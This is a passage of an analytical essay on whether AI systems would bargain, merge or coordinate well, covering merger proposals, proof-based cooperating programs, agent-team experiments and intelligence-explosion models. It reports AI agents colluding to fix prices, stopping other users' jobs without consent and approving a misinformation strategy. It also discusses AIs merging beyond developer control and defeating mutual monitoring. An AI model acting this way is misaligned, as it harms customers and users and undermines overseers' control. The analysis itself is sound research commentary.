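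When two AIs with similar training bargain, they will probably interpret the same evidence in similar ways, so they should disagree less about who would win a conflict. But if both are improving quickly, neither can be sure which will be ahead next month. Greater intelligence therefore seems likely to help more with disagreements about the facts than with broken promises.

### When beliefs would converge

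In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about when such disagreements should disappear, which Fearon summarises as the claim that rational agents can't "agree to disagree". Suppose two agents start with the same probabilities and then see different evidence. If their new estimates of an event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, the estimates must be equal.

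This is surprising because the agents don't have to show each other their evidence. Suppose A announces its estimate of 0.75, and B takes A to be honest and rational. B can infer that A has seen something encouraging, so it raises its own estimate from 0.4 and announces the new figure. A adjusts its estimate in response, and they continue until the figures match. If they met at 0.6, the range of deals from 0.5 to 0.7 would reappear. Under these conditions, Japan could have persuaded Russia by announcing its estimate, without revealing its war plan.

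The theorem doesn't account for the incentive to lie. If A's real estimate is 0.6, it can try to get better terms by announcing 0.75, and since B knows this, B learns very little from the announcement. The theorem also assumes flawless reasoning. Fearon points out that analysts with the same information can reach different conclusions because wars are complicated. This would apply to AIs too, since they also have to approximate. Finally, the theorem is about beliefs, so it doesn't show that two AIs that agree on every fact would keep their promises.

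Copies of one model come closer to starting with the same probabilities than any two governments do. They also share mistakes, but correlated errors do less harm in bargaining than in research. If both AIs wrongly think that A would win a war with probability 0.8, they can still avoid the war by agreeing to give A a share between 0.7 and 0.9, although B then gives away more than it needed to.

### Merging

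Wei Dai's proposal deals with broken promises by leaving nobody to break them. Two AIs with different goals would merge in roughly four steps:

1. Each AI reveals its goals to the other, ideally as a utility function.
2. They bargain over the weight that each set of goals will get, with more weight for the AI that would do better in a fight.
3. They build a new agent, or turn themselves into one, that maximises the weighted sum *wU*ₐ + (1 − *w*)*U*ᵦ, where *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ are their utility functions and *w* is A's weight.
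4. Each checks that the new agent really has these goals and then hands over its resources.

The AIs could hand over the resources in small instalments, so that neither would gain much by cheating partway through. Once they have finished, it no longer matters which would have grown faster, because the weights are fixed. They also no longer have to fear a surprise attack from each other. Countries have no way to make such a deal. The closest human equivalent Dai could suggest was two people having and raising children together.

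A weighted sum can leave one party with nothing, however. Suppose A wants as many telescopes as possible, B wants as many trees as possible, and they merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each plot of land can hold one telescope or two trees, the merged agent scores 0.6 for a telescope and 0.8 for the trees, so it will plant trees everywhere and A will get nothing despite its larger weight. A might accept this risk if it did not know beforehand which goal would be easier to satisfy. Otherwise it would insist on a guaranteed share of the land, and the agreement would be more like a treaty than a merger.

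Yudkowsky goes further than Dai and expects that sufficiently intelligent agents will be able to reason about one another's code and so act as a single agent, whatever their separate goals. People could not join such agreements, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so could not tell which promises it would keep. If he is right, setting AIs to watch each other would stop protecting us once they became capable enough. But he is describing minds far beyond any that exist, and his claim depends on their being transparent to one another as well as intelligent.

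*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, imagines such a merger. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival, each build a superintelligence with goals that its makers didn't intend. As war approaches, the two governments accept a peace treaty negotiated by their AIs, and agree that a new, jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 will enforce it. New tamper-evident chips are supposed to prevent cheating. But the real treaty is between the two AIs, because Consensus-1 inherits a compromise between their goals. In the story's other ending, the American AI is aligned with a committee of company leaders and officials. The Chinese AI is still misaligned but weaker, so it cooperates in return for resources in deep space.

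That second agreement divides resources without combining anyone's goals. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. One commenter on the LessWrong version understood the scenario's treaty to mean that one AI could use at most 25% of the resources in space and another at most 50%, with a robotic police force to enforce the limits. These stories make the proposal easier to picture, but they aren't evidence that it would work, because their writers decide whether the inspections succeed.

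### What could prevent a merger

Current AIs have no utility function to hand over, and nobody has found a part of a neural network that lists its goals. Reading a rival's weights might reveal its goals about as well as a brain scan reveals a person's. Dai has replied that the AIs wouldn't need to write their goals down, because a successor could consult both networks and add up their evaluations. He also expects AIs whose goals are easy to separate from the rest of their thinking to have an advantage, because they could merge more easily.

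The verdicts would have to be fairly consistent for this to work. GPT-5.4 often failed Ajayi and colleagues' consistency test, so a successor would inherit inconsistent verdicts. The two networks would also need a common scale. If one doubled every score it gave, its preferences wouldn't change, but it would have twice the influence on the sum.

An AI could also cheat during the inspection. It might show a harmless version of itself while running another, or hide copies that aren't bound by the deal. This is easier for software than for an army. The other AI could test a copy in many imaginary situations, but the copy might recognise the test and change its behaviour. Tamper-evident chips would help with some of this if both sides trusted whoever made and inspected them.

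A simpler obstacle for today's AIs is that they can't commit themselves to anything for long. A company can retrain its model at any time, so the model's promise is only as reliable as the company's. Dai points out that an AI that allows people to shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. He sees this as a danger, because the ability to merge may be an important competitive advantage, and AIs under human control would lack it. It also means that while developers keep that control, a real merger could happen only if they agreed to it or didn't know about it.

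The AIs also have conflicting interests over the weights. In the example with odds of 0.6, both prefer any weight for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, but within this range, whatever one gains the other loses. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the point that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If *x* is A's weight, that product is (*x* − 0.5)(0.7 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 0.6. But both AIs would have to accept Nash's rule and report their positions honestly. A could also arm itself before the talks. If it raised its chance of winning to 0.7, the range would move to between 0.6 and 0.8. B would have the same incentive, and the two could waste a great deal on weapons they never used.

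Dai thinks people fail to cooperate more often because they can't enforce deals than because they can't agree on terms. That seems right for much of office life, where everyone would agree to stop shirking and creating pointless paperwork if someone could enforce the agreement. It is less obviously right for wars, where each side may hold out for better terms.

Robin Hanson argues that agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly, because coordination depends on many other things. His objection would apply even if the merger went perfectly. Anthropic's committee experiment supports him, since most of its models chose badly in groups even though the agents shared a goal. Dai can reply that much of the waste in large organisations comes from clashing interests, such as managers who build empires, and that a merger would remove those interests. But the merged agent would still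 have to get the right facts to the right part of itself.

### Programs that read each other's code

Two AIs could also cooperate while keeping their separate goals, because each can see that the other will cooperate. Theorists study this with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who can't inspect each other's reasoning will both defect (betray each other), because each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

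Suppose the players are programs, and each can read the other's source code before it moves. The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two such programs form a program equilibrium, a pair in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. But the arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent did the same, neither would ever finish.

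Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When FairBot plays against itself, it seems equally possible that both copies will find a proof and that neither will. Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let *P* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The proof then goes as follows:

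1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true.
2. This follows directly from FairBot's code, so the system of arithmetic that FairBot uses can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this only if it can also prove *P* itself. So *P* has a proof.
4. Both copies find the proof, and both cooperate.

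The argument still works when two FairBots are written in different programming languages, and sometimes even when they reason from different axioms. Neither can be cheated, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

In his Palladium essay, Tivy writes that two AIs that could each prove the other would cooperate might solve the problem of division, but that any attempt to build them immediately runs into the theorems of Gödel and Löb. He is wrong, because such programs exist on paper, and they cooperate because of Löb's theorem. The theorem was an obstacle for an AI trying to prove that everything its successor proved would be true. FairBot needs this guarantee for only one statement, and its own code provides it.

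Barasz and colleagues were dissatisfied that FairBot cooperates even with programs that cooperate with everyone, since those programs would never punish it for defecting. They designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues defended this by comparing such cooperators to a cold virus, which "chooses" not to make us sicker, though nobody thinks we owe it a favour.

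PrudentBot could never prove what a person will do, so it would always defect against people, which gives Yudkowsky's claim some support. But the game is played only once, with no court and nothing at stake afterwards. People who can't read each other's minds often cooperate because they expect to meet again, and they could deal with AIs the same way as long as the AIs had something to lose.

The proof also requires that each program receive the other's true source code, and that this be the code that actually runs. The system of logic must be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes this assumption explicit in its version of the argument. FairBot can work even if it searches only proofs up to a fixed length, but the search might still take impossibly long. Nobody can prove in this way what a large neural network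 will do, even with access to all its weights.

The prisoner's dilemma is also easier than most real disputes because it has only one obvious way to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs like theirs would still have to bargain over which to choose. Dividing a prize among three programs by majority vote would be harder still, since any two could agree to leave out the third. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They had shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical.

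### An agreement that AIs did reach

AIs can sometimes reach agreements without any of these mechanisms. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents sold goods and set their own prices. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such a market, sellers who can't make deals undercut one another until almost no profit is left.

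When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One remarked in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched prices to the penny.

The second result is more interesting because the agents reached an understanding without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained that people do this by using focal points, choices that stand out to everyone. In Goldstein's example, players win if they all guess the same number, and most people choose 1. He worries that AIs and people would share too few focal points to keep a war within limits. Copies of one model should share plenty, since they often make the same choice without consulting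 each other. This tendency made agents flood a queue, and it can also help them fix prices.

But price-fixing between near-identical sellers is an easy case, because almost everything that makes bargaining difficult in Fearon's model was missing. The sellers all had the same costs, so an equal price was an obvious compromise and nobody had a secret to bluff about. Any price cut would show up on the board, and the other sellers could respond in the next round. No seller was about to become much stronger than the rest, and none could destroy the others with a surprise attack. The customers, who had no say, paid for the agreement.

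Similar agents sometimes fail to cooperate even when they can talk, as the mass betrayal in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma shows. A better test of whether rival AIs can make peace would have models from different companies act as sellers with secret, unequal costs, and would let one seller put the others out of business for good.

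## Whether groups of AIs bear the coordination costs of human organisations

Even AIs with nothing to quarrel about have to divide up their work, and a group can waste much of its effort doing so. A group's coordination cost is the output it loses to duplication, conflict, waiting and communication. In human organisations this cost tends to rise with size, which is one reason the world has millions of firms instead of one that does everything. If AIs face the same cost, a million AI researchers will achieve much less than a million times what one can.

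### Why human organisations lose output as they grow

Part of the loss comes from private interests. A firm's owners want profit, while its employees want good pay, promotion and light work. Economists call this conflict an agency problem. Firms spend money on supervisors, audits and bonuses to reduce it, but employees still do some things that serve themselves rather than the firm. The temptation grows as the group gets larger, because each member's effort makes less difference and others are less likely to notice if someone works less hard.

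Organisations also lose information on its way from the people who have it to the people who decide. Some employees hide bad news, but even honest ones can't tell their managers everything they know. Orders also degrade on the way down, which the economist Oliver Williamson modelled in 1967 by assuming that each level of management carries out only part of what the level above intended. If each level preserves 90%, only 59% remains after five levels.

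Communication takes time even when everyone is honest and wants the same thing. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, made this point famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because the experienced ones have to stop and teach the new ones. Teaching is slow in most jobs, and an engineer takes years to train, can work in only one place at a time, and takes their skills with them when they leave.

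Some of these problems could be easier for AIs to avoid than others. Slow teaching should be the easiest, because a developer can start another instance of a trained model in moments. AIs may also have no private interests, if their training and instructions don't give them any. They read and write much faster than people, but the number of pairs that might need to communicate grows just as steeply with the size of the group. Missing information looks hardest to avoid, because each instance sees only its own context and has to pass on whatever the others need to know.

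### The case that AIs would escape these costs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an AI project could avoid much of the inefficiency that limits large human organisations. The parts of an AI need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole, which would greatly reduce agency problems. Loyal parts would also keep secrets better, since no disgruntled employee could sell the plans to a rival.

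Kaj Sotala gave a longer list of advantages in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). He agreed with Shulman that copies could put a shared goal before their own survival, and with Good that machines could exchange ideas faster than people can speak. He also thought one mind could give another a skill by copying the part of itself that contains that skill. The size of the workforce would depend on the supply of computers, and new workers would not need years to grow up and go to school.

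The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied similar ideas to business in an essay about firms whose workers and managers are all AIs, which he later turned into an animated film, *What will automated firms look like?* In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he complains that people ask how clever each AI will be and overlook the collective advantages of being digital. Developers can copy AIs, merge them, and distil them (train a smaller model to imitate a larger one). A firm could put a copy of its best manager in charge of every team. A successful firm could also copy itself whole, which human firms can't do because much of what makes them work is in particular people's heads.

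These arguments describe what AIs could be like, and developers may build them differently. Bostrom's point that the parts *need not* have separate preferences does not help if a company rewards each instance for its own results, or if the instances work for different customers. Merging is the furthest from present practice because, as Hanson objected to Shulman, there may be no easy way to combine what different copies have learned. Copying solves Brooks's problem of teaching newcomers the trade, but new copies still have to learn what happened on the project last week.

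### Communication and divided work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. It tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

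| Arrangement | Turns per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Agents that work apart and combine their answers | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate as equals | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Agents under an orchestrator, which hands out tasks and checks results | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Agents under an orchestrator that also talk to one another | 44.3 | 45.2% |

Teams thus took up to six times as many turns as a single agent and on average did no better. But the results differed widely between tasks. In financial analysis, agents under an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent, because one could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft planning, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe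 and another check the inventory, although the recipe took only a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

The number of turns rose faster than the number of agents. For a team of *n* agents, Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, doubling a team from five agents to ten triples the turns, from about 51 to 157. If the exponent were 1, each new agent would add the same number of turns. Brooks's count of pairs grows with an exponent close to 2. Kim and colleagues conclude that on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little capacity to reason well. The evidence for that limit is thin, since most of their teams were very small, and in a separate test one Google model did best in teams of seven.

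Their most reliable finding is that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. Better models should therefore make teams unnecessary for any given task, but people will then give the models harder tasks, on which teams may help again.

The fixed budget makes these results less relevant to growing organisations, because a firm that hires more people also gains their working hours. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) let the total grow and measured how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) groups of agents used to build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell until the group reached about eight agents and then rose. Economists describe the same pattern in firms, where growth first lowers the cost of each unit of output and later raises it. *Reliable agent engineering should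 integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes using that economic theory to decide how large a group of agents should be. But the limit of about eight agents applies to one kind of project with one way of organising the work, and much larger groups have done well elsewhere.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They had identical instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. These totals overstate the team's advantage, because it used 27 million tokens while the independent agents used 6.5 million, and it could search anywhere while they had to concentrate on the core parts of each program. About half of the flaws the team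 found were outside those parts. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to find about as many flaws per token.

The forum did not greatly reduce the resources needed to find each flaw, but talking to each other did not obviously make the 45 agents less efficient, even though the rising number of turns in small teams would lead one to expect it. The agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and kept finding new ones at a steady rate. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the team was also searching in places, or in ways, that the independent agents were not. The task suited the team because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work.

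Building a game together was much harder. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to produce a browser-based text fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, and someone had to merge each change into the main version. Proposals from the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively and completed few. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model, both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

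Anthropic treats it as a failure to work together when agents stay in their own files, but this is also standard advice in software engineering, because programmers who own separate parts of a program have less to discuss. It works well if the parts fit together, and the share of merged changes doesn't measure whether they do. The agents' games were bad whichever model wrote them. They ran at a speed people couldn't follow, and their controls made no sense. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one in charge as chief executive, made little difference.

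### Agents that serve different people

The game-builders all had the same assignment, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users want different things from a shared resource. It compared one agent that served everyone (a "coordinator") with a team in which each agent served one person. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's appointment book, and group orders and bookings. Current models could handle each request, so differences between the arrangements should reflect coordination.

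In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a budget too small for all of them. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible total:

| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As often happens in human committees, members of larger teams were less likely to act. In teams of four that could send messages, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once during the night, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Sonnet 5 had been the best at sharing work on the game, so an AI that collaborates well on one kind of project may do badly on another.

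Agents running on OpenAI's models and on Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times a night, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI judged whether there had been agreement, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's. Nights with such interference usually produced a higher total than nights without it in the same scenario, so stopping another agent's job may help the group even when it wrongs that agent's user.

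Each agent was told to serve its own user and none was told to maximise the total, so incompetence alone does not explain the low totals. Paliskara and colleagues tested this by adding a team leader with no jobs of its own. Claude teams of every size did better with a leader. When the leader was told to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen still did not. In the queue for merging code, telling Opus 5 agents the order of priority worked about as well as adding a leader.

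In the clinic, three added instructions prevented most failures. The calendar was full, so to fit in an urgent patient an agent had to move a routine appointment and then rebook the displaced patient. Opus 5 teams did both in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%, and with Sonnet 5 it rose from 65.3% to 91.8%.

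These gains are weaker evidence about teamwork than they seem. Paliskara and colleagues gave the new instructions only to the teams, and a coordinator might have improved with them too. Much of the original trouble came from agents' reluctance to displace a routine patient. In the scenarios that spread a patient's details over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of failed cases. Opus 5 teams even succeeded more often when their agents couldn't message one another (81.0% against 69.5%).

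Late messages caused more of the trouble in group orders and bookings. One user would ask for something specific, such as only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before seeing it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. The teams honoured the request in 46% of plain reruns. With the same model, but with ordering software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, they honoured it in 73%.

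### Facts, warnings and lessons that go missing

Agents with a common goal can also fail to communicate. Cemri et al. (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. Some types arise from the design of the system, some from poor checking of the result, and some between agents, as when one withholds information or ignores what another has said. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they warn that better models will not be enough, because even sophisticated individuals can fail badly in a flawed organisation. They studied models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so their work is a better guide to how teams fail than to how often they fail now.

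Some of the 14 types depend on how the agents share their records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that losing the conversation history and repeating a step don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context. But agents with separate principals and private information have other failures that agents in a single shared system can't have. Reorganising a team to avoid some failures can therefore introduce others.

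A manager may also lack information about what its staff can do. *MonoScale* (2026) describes a team of ten agents that had to check a claim against a scientific paper. The managing agent kept sending the task to a text-search specialist, although another agent could read the paper's images, one of which contained the answer. After some practice tasks, the manager had a record of what each agent was good at and chose the right one. A new human manager has much the same problem, but the AI manager's record is a file that any other manager can use.

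Values can be lost in the same way as facts. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built simulated consultancies and software teams out of Claude agents. They based ten business problems on real American enforcement cases. In one, a bank wanted higher profits, which a real lender had achieved through discrimination. Groups of Opus 4.1 agents produced more effective proposals than a single agent, but their proposals more often broke the rules of conduct that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Human raters who didn't know the source of each proposal scored the groups' proposals 0.38 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

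A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered whether the plan would hurt anyone. In a group, an agent with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, usually did not. Agents with broader jobs did object, but the others ignored them and later stopped emailing them. In a software team whose task was to recommend news articles, one agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had designed a more balanced method, yet it approved the strategy without comment.

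This is a difficulty for Bostrom's argument. The agents were copies of one model with a shared goal and no careers to advance, so they had no agency problem in the economist's sense. The group still did things that a single member would probably have refused to do, so having loyal members doesn't guarantee that a group will be loyal. The result varies between models, however. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models, and groups of the small GPT-5-mini were much less effective than a single agent because they couldn't format their emails correctly.

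Lessons from experience are also hard to pass on. In the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, 27 agents work eight hours a day on goals such as opening an online shop or reducing poverty. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich (2026) reports on them as an outside observer. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its notes, and it summarises them when they grow too long. The summaries tend to keep a conclusion, such as that an issue is resolved, but drop the doubts about it. If the conclusion is wrong, other agents may write it into their own documents and build on it.

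The agents know that they forget, so they write guides for newcomers, lists of lessons and long histories. But they don't direct newcomers to the guides, hardly anyone reads the histories, and they learn the same lessons again. Many offices have the same problem with their shared drives. The Village shows a weakness in the hope that AIs will pass on knowledge by copying it, though it is not a controlled experiment. Copying a file takes little effort, but it takes judgment to choose what is worth recording and to get another agent to read it at the right moment.

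### Whether the costs are permanent

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the main reason to expect improvement. Developers of the first agent teams wrote instructions that fixed each agent's role and sometimes the number of agents. Similarly, users once had to tell language models to "think step by step", until companies trained models to do so unprompted. Epoch AI expects models to learn teamwork through training too, finding out by trial and error when to call on other instances, how to split a task and how to settle conflicts.

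Companies have good reason to pay for this training. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a research tool with several agents outperformed a single agent by 90%, using 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI concedes that such gains depend on tasks that split into parts without much shared context. It believes most economically valuable work is like this but offers no measurements to support that. It also forecasts only a year or two ahead and is most confident about agents from one provider.

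Later results partly support the forecast. Groups of Sonnet 4.6 agents abandoned most of their shared work, while groups of Sonnet 5 agents completed most of it. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between groups and single agents shrank by about 90% in the consultancies and almost vanished in a task about treating hospital patients. But the gap stayed the same for the news recommender, which supports the warning by Cemri et al. that better models won't be enough. *Worse Together* also fits that warning, since much newer models still did far worse than a coordinator. Anthropic sees no sign that these failures are permanent or that they will go away without work.

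None of these experiments gave the same task to a group of people, so they can't show whether AIs coordinate better or worse than people do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, possibly more frequently. That may have been true of the models of the time, but human organisations rarely improve as much as Anthropic's game-building teams did between model versions.

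Most of the coordination costs in these experiments therefore look temporary, because better training, clearer instructions or software changes have already removed some of them. Two would remain even with perfect teamwork. The first arises because some work has to be done in order. If a tenth of a project can't be split up, eighty agents can finish it at most nine times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, affects how quickly AIs could improve AI. The second arises because users want incompatible things. A company can train its own agents to put the team first, but a patient who sends an agent to compete for a scarce appointment doesn't want it to put other patients first. Paliskara and colleagues point out that where agents from many users meet by chance, there may be no team leader to appoint and nobody who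 can give them all the same instructions.

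## What error and division do to the speed of an intelligence explosion

Errors, quarrels and poor teamwork waste research effort. Whether this waste would stop an intelligence explosion depends mainly on whether it grows as AIs become better and more numerous.

### More researchers against harder ideas

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two forces with a toy model. In the model, AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each paper they write makes AI software more efficient. At the start, one AI writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two AIs.

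The easiest ideas have now been used, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes three, two AIs can write them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time the number of AIs doubles, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. But if the number of papers triples each time, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing.

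If half of all papers are wrong and therefore useless, every doubling takes twice as long. The eight months become sixteen, but the explosion still happens.

Duplication can do more damage than mistakes. Suppose every paper is sound, but the AIs repeat one another's work so much that doubling their number yields only 50% more new papers. Each doubling needs 50% more papers than the last, so every doubling takes two months. Progress is still fast, but it no longer accelerates. With two AIs, duplication wastes only a quarter of the work, half as much as the mistakes did, but it stops the acceleration because the waste rises to 44% with four AIs and 58% with eight.

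### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes from the economist Charles Jones. For fixed hardware and AIs that do all the research, it becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how well research effort adds up across many workers. Doubling the number of workers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5. λ appears in the exponent because better software lets the same chips do more research. The constant *c* includes any fixed factor that speeds up or slows down research.

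Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table shows three cases with β = 0.5. In cases one and three, the first doubling takes six months, roughly Forethought's estimate of the current doubling time for AI software.

| Case | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
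| λ = 0.7, with *c* halved | 12 months | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| λ = 0.4 | 6 months | 6.4 months | 7.9 months | 11.2 months | 7 years |

Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last if λ is 0.7, but 1.07 times as long if λ is 0.4, so progress slows down in the second case. If a constant rate of wasted work halved *c*, every doubling would take twice as long, but this wouldn't affect whether the doubling times shrink. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that in a wider class of equations too, multiplying the rate of progress by a small constant usually doesn't change the type of growth.

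Wasted work delays the AIs' next improvement to their software but doesn't prevent it, because they keep using the improvements they have already made. If each improvement helped them only once, losing two fifths of the work could end an explosion.

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, growth will accelerate unless the useful share of the work falls by at least 13% every time *A* doubles. At that rate, the share would be a quarter of its starting value after ten doublings. Anyone who expects error and division to prevent an explosion therefore needs to explain why AIs would waste a growing share of their work as they improved.

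### Losses that could grow

The similarity of AIs to one another may be such a reason. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher tries one at random. On average, ten researchers will try 9.6 different ideas, and a hundred will try 63. But if the researchers are copies of a model that only ever thinks of the same ten ideas, ten copies will try 6.5 of them and a hundred will try all ten. Having ten times as many researchers multiplies the number of ideas tried by 6.6 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second, as if λ were 0.82 and 0.19. With a β of 0.5, only the varied researchers would produce an explosion. Better coordination would help the copies only a little, because they would still think of only ten of the 100 ideas.

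In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a hundred Einsteins with the same biases might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the sameness of current AIs a severe but not permanent limitation. Developers can change a neural network far more easily than a brain, so he expects that they could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

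Even when researchers are varied, adding more of them can speed up progress only so much. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements one after another. Trammell therefore adds to the model the technology that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual equation holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

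Factions would not necessarily be as damaging. If AIs split into two equal groups that shared nothing, each would progress at 62% of the pace of a united group when λ is 0.7, and both would still accelerate. The number of factions would have to keep growing to prevent an explosion. This could happen if no group could hold together with more than a thousand AIs, much as some of De Marzo and colleagues' simulated groups failed to agree beyond a certain size. Running more AIs would then only create more groups. If the groups also kept their discoveries secret, none would gain from the growing total, and progress would slow unless the individual AIs became cleverer.

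This is the best version of the argument from factionalism, but it depends on both the size limit and the secrecy. Discoveries leak, and rivals can buy, steal or copy them. And a group that learned to stay united with ten thousand members would overtake the others. AIs may even divide less than people do in one respect. Trammell points out that, unlike human researchers, they presumably won't be tempted to leave a leading laboratory and found a competitor.

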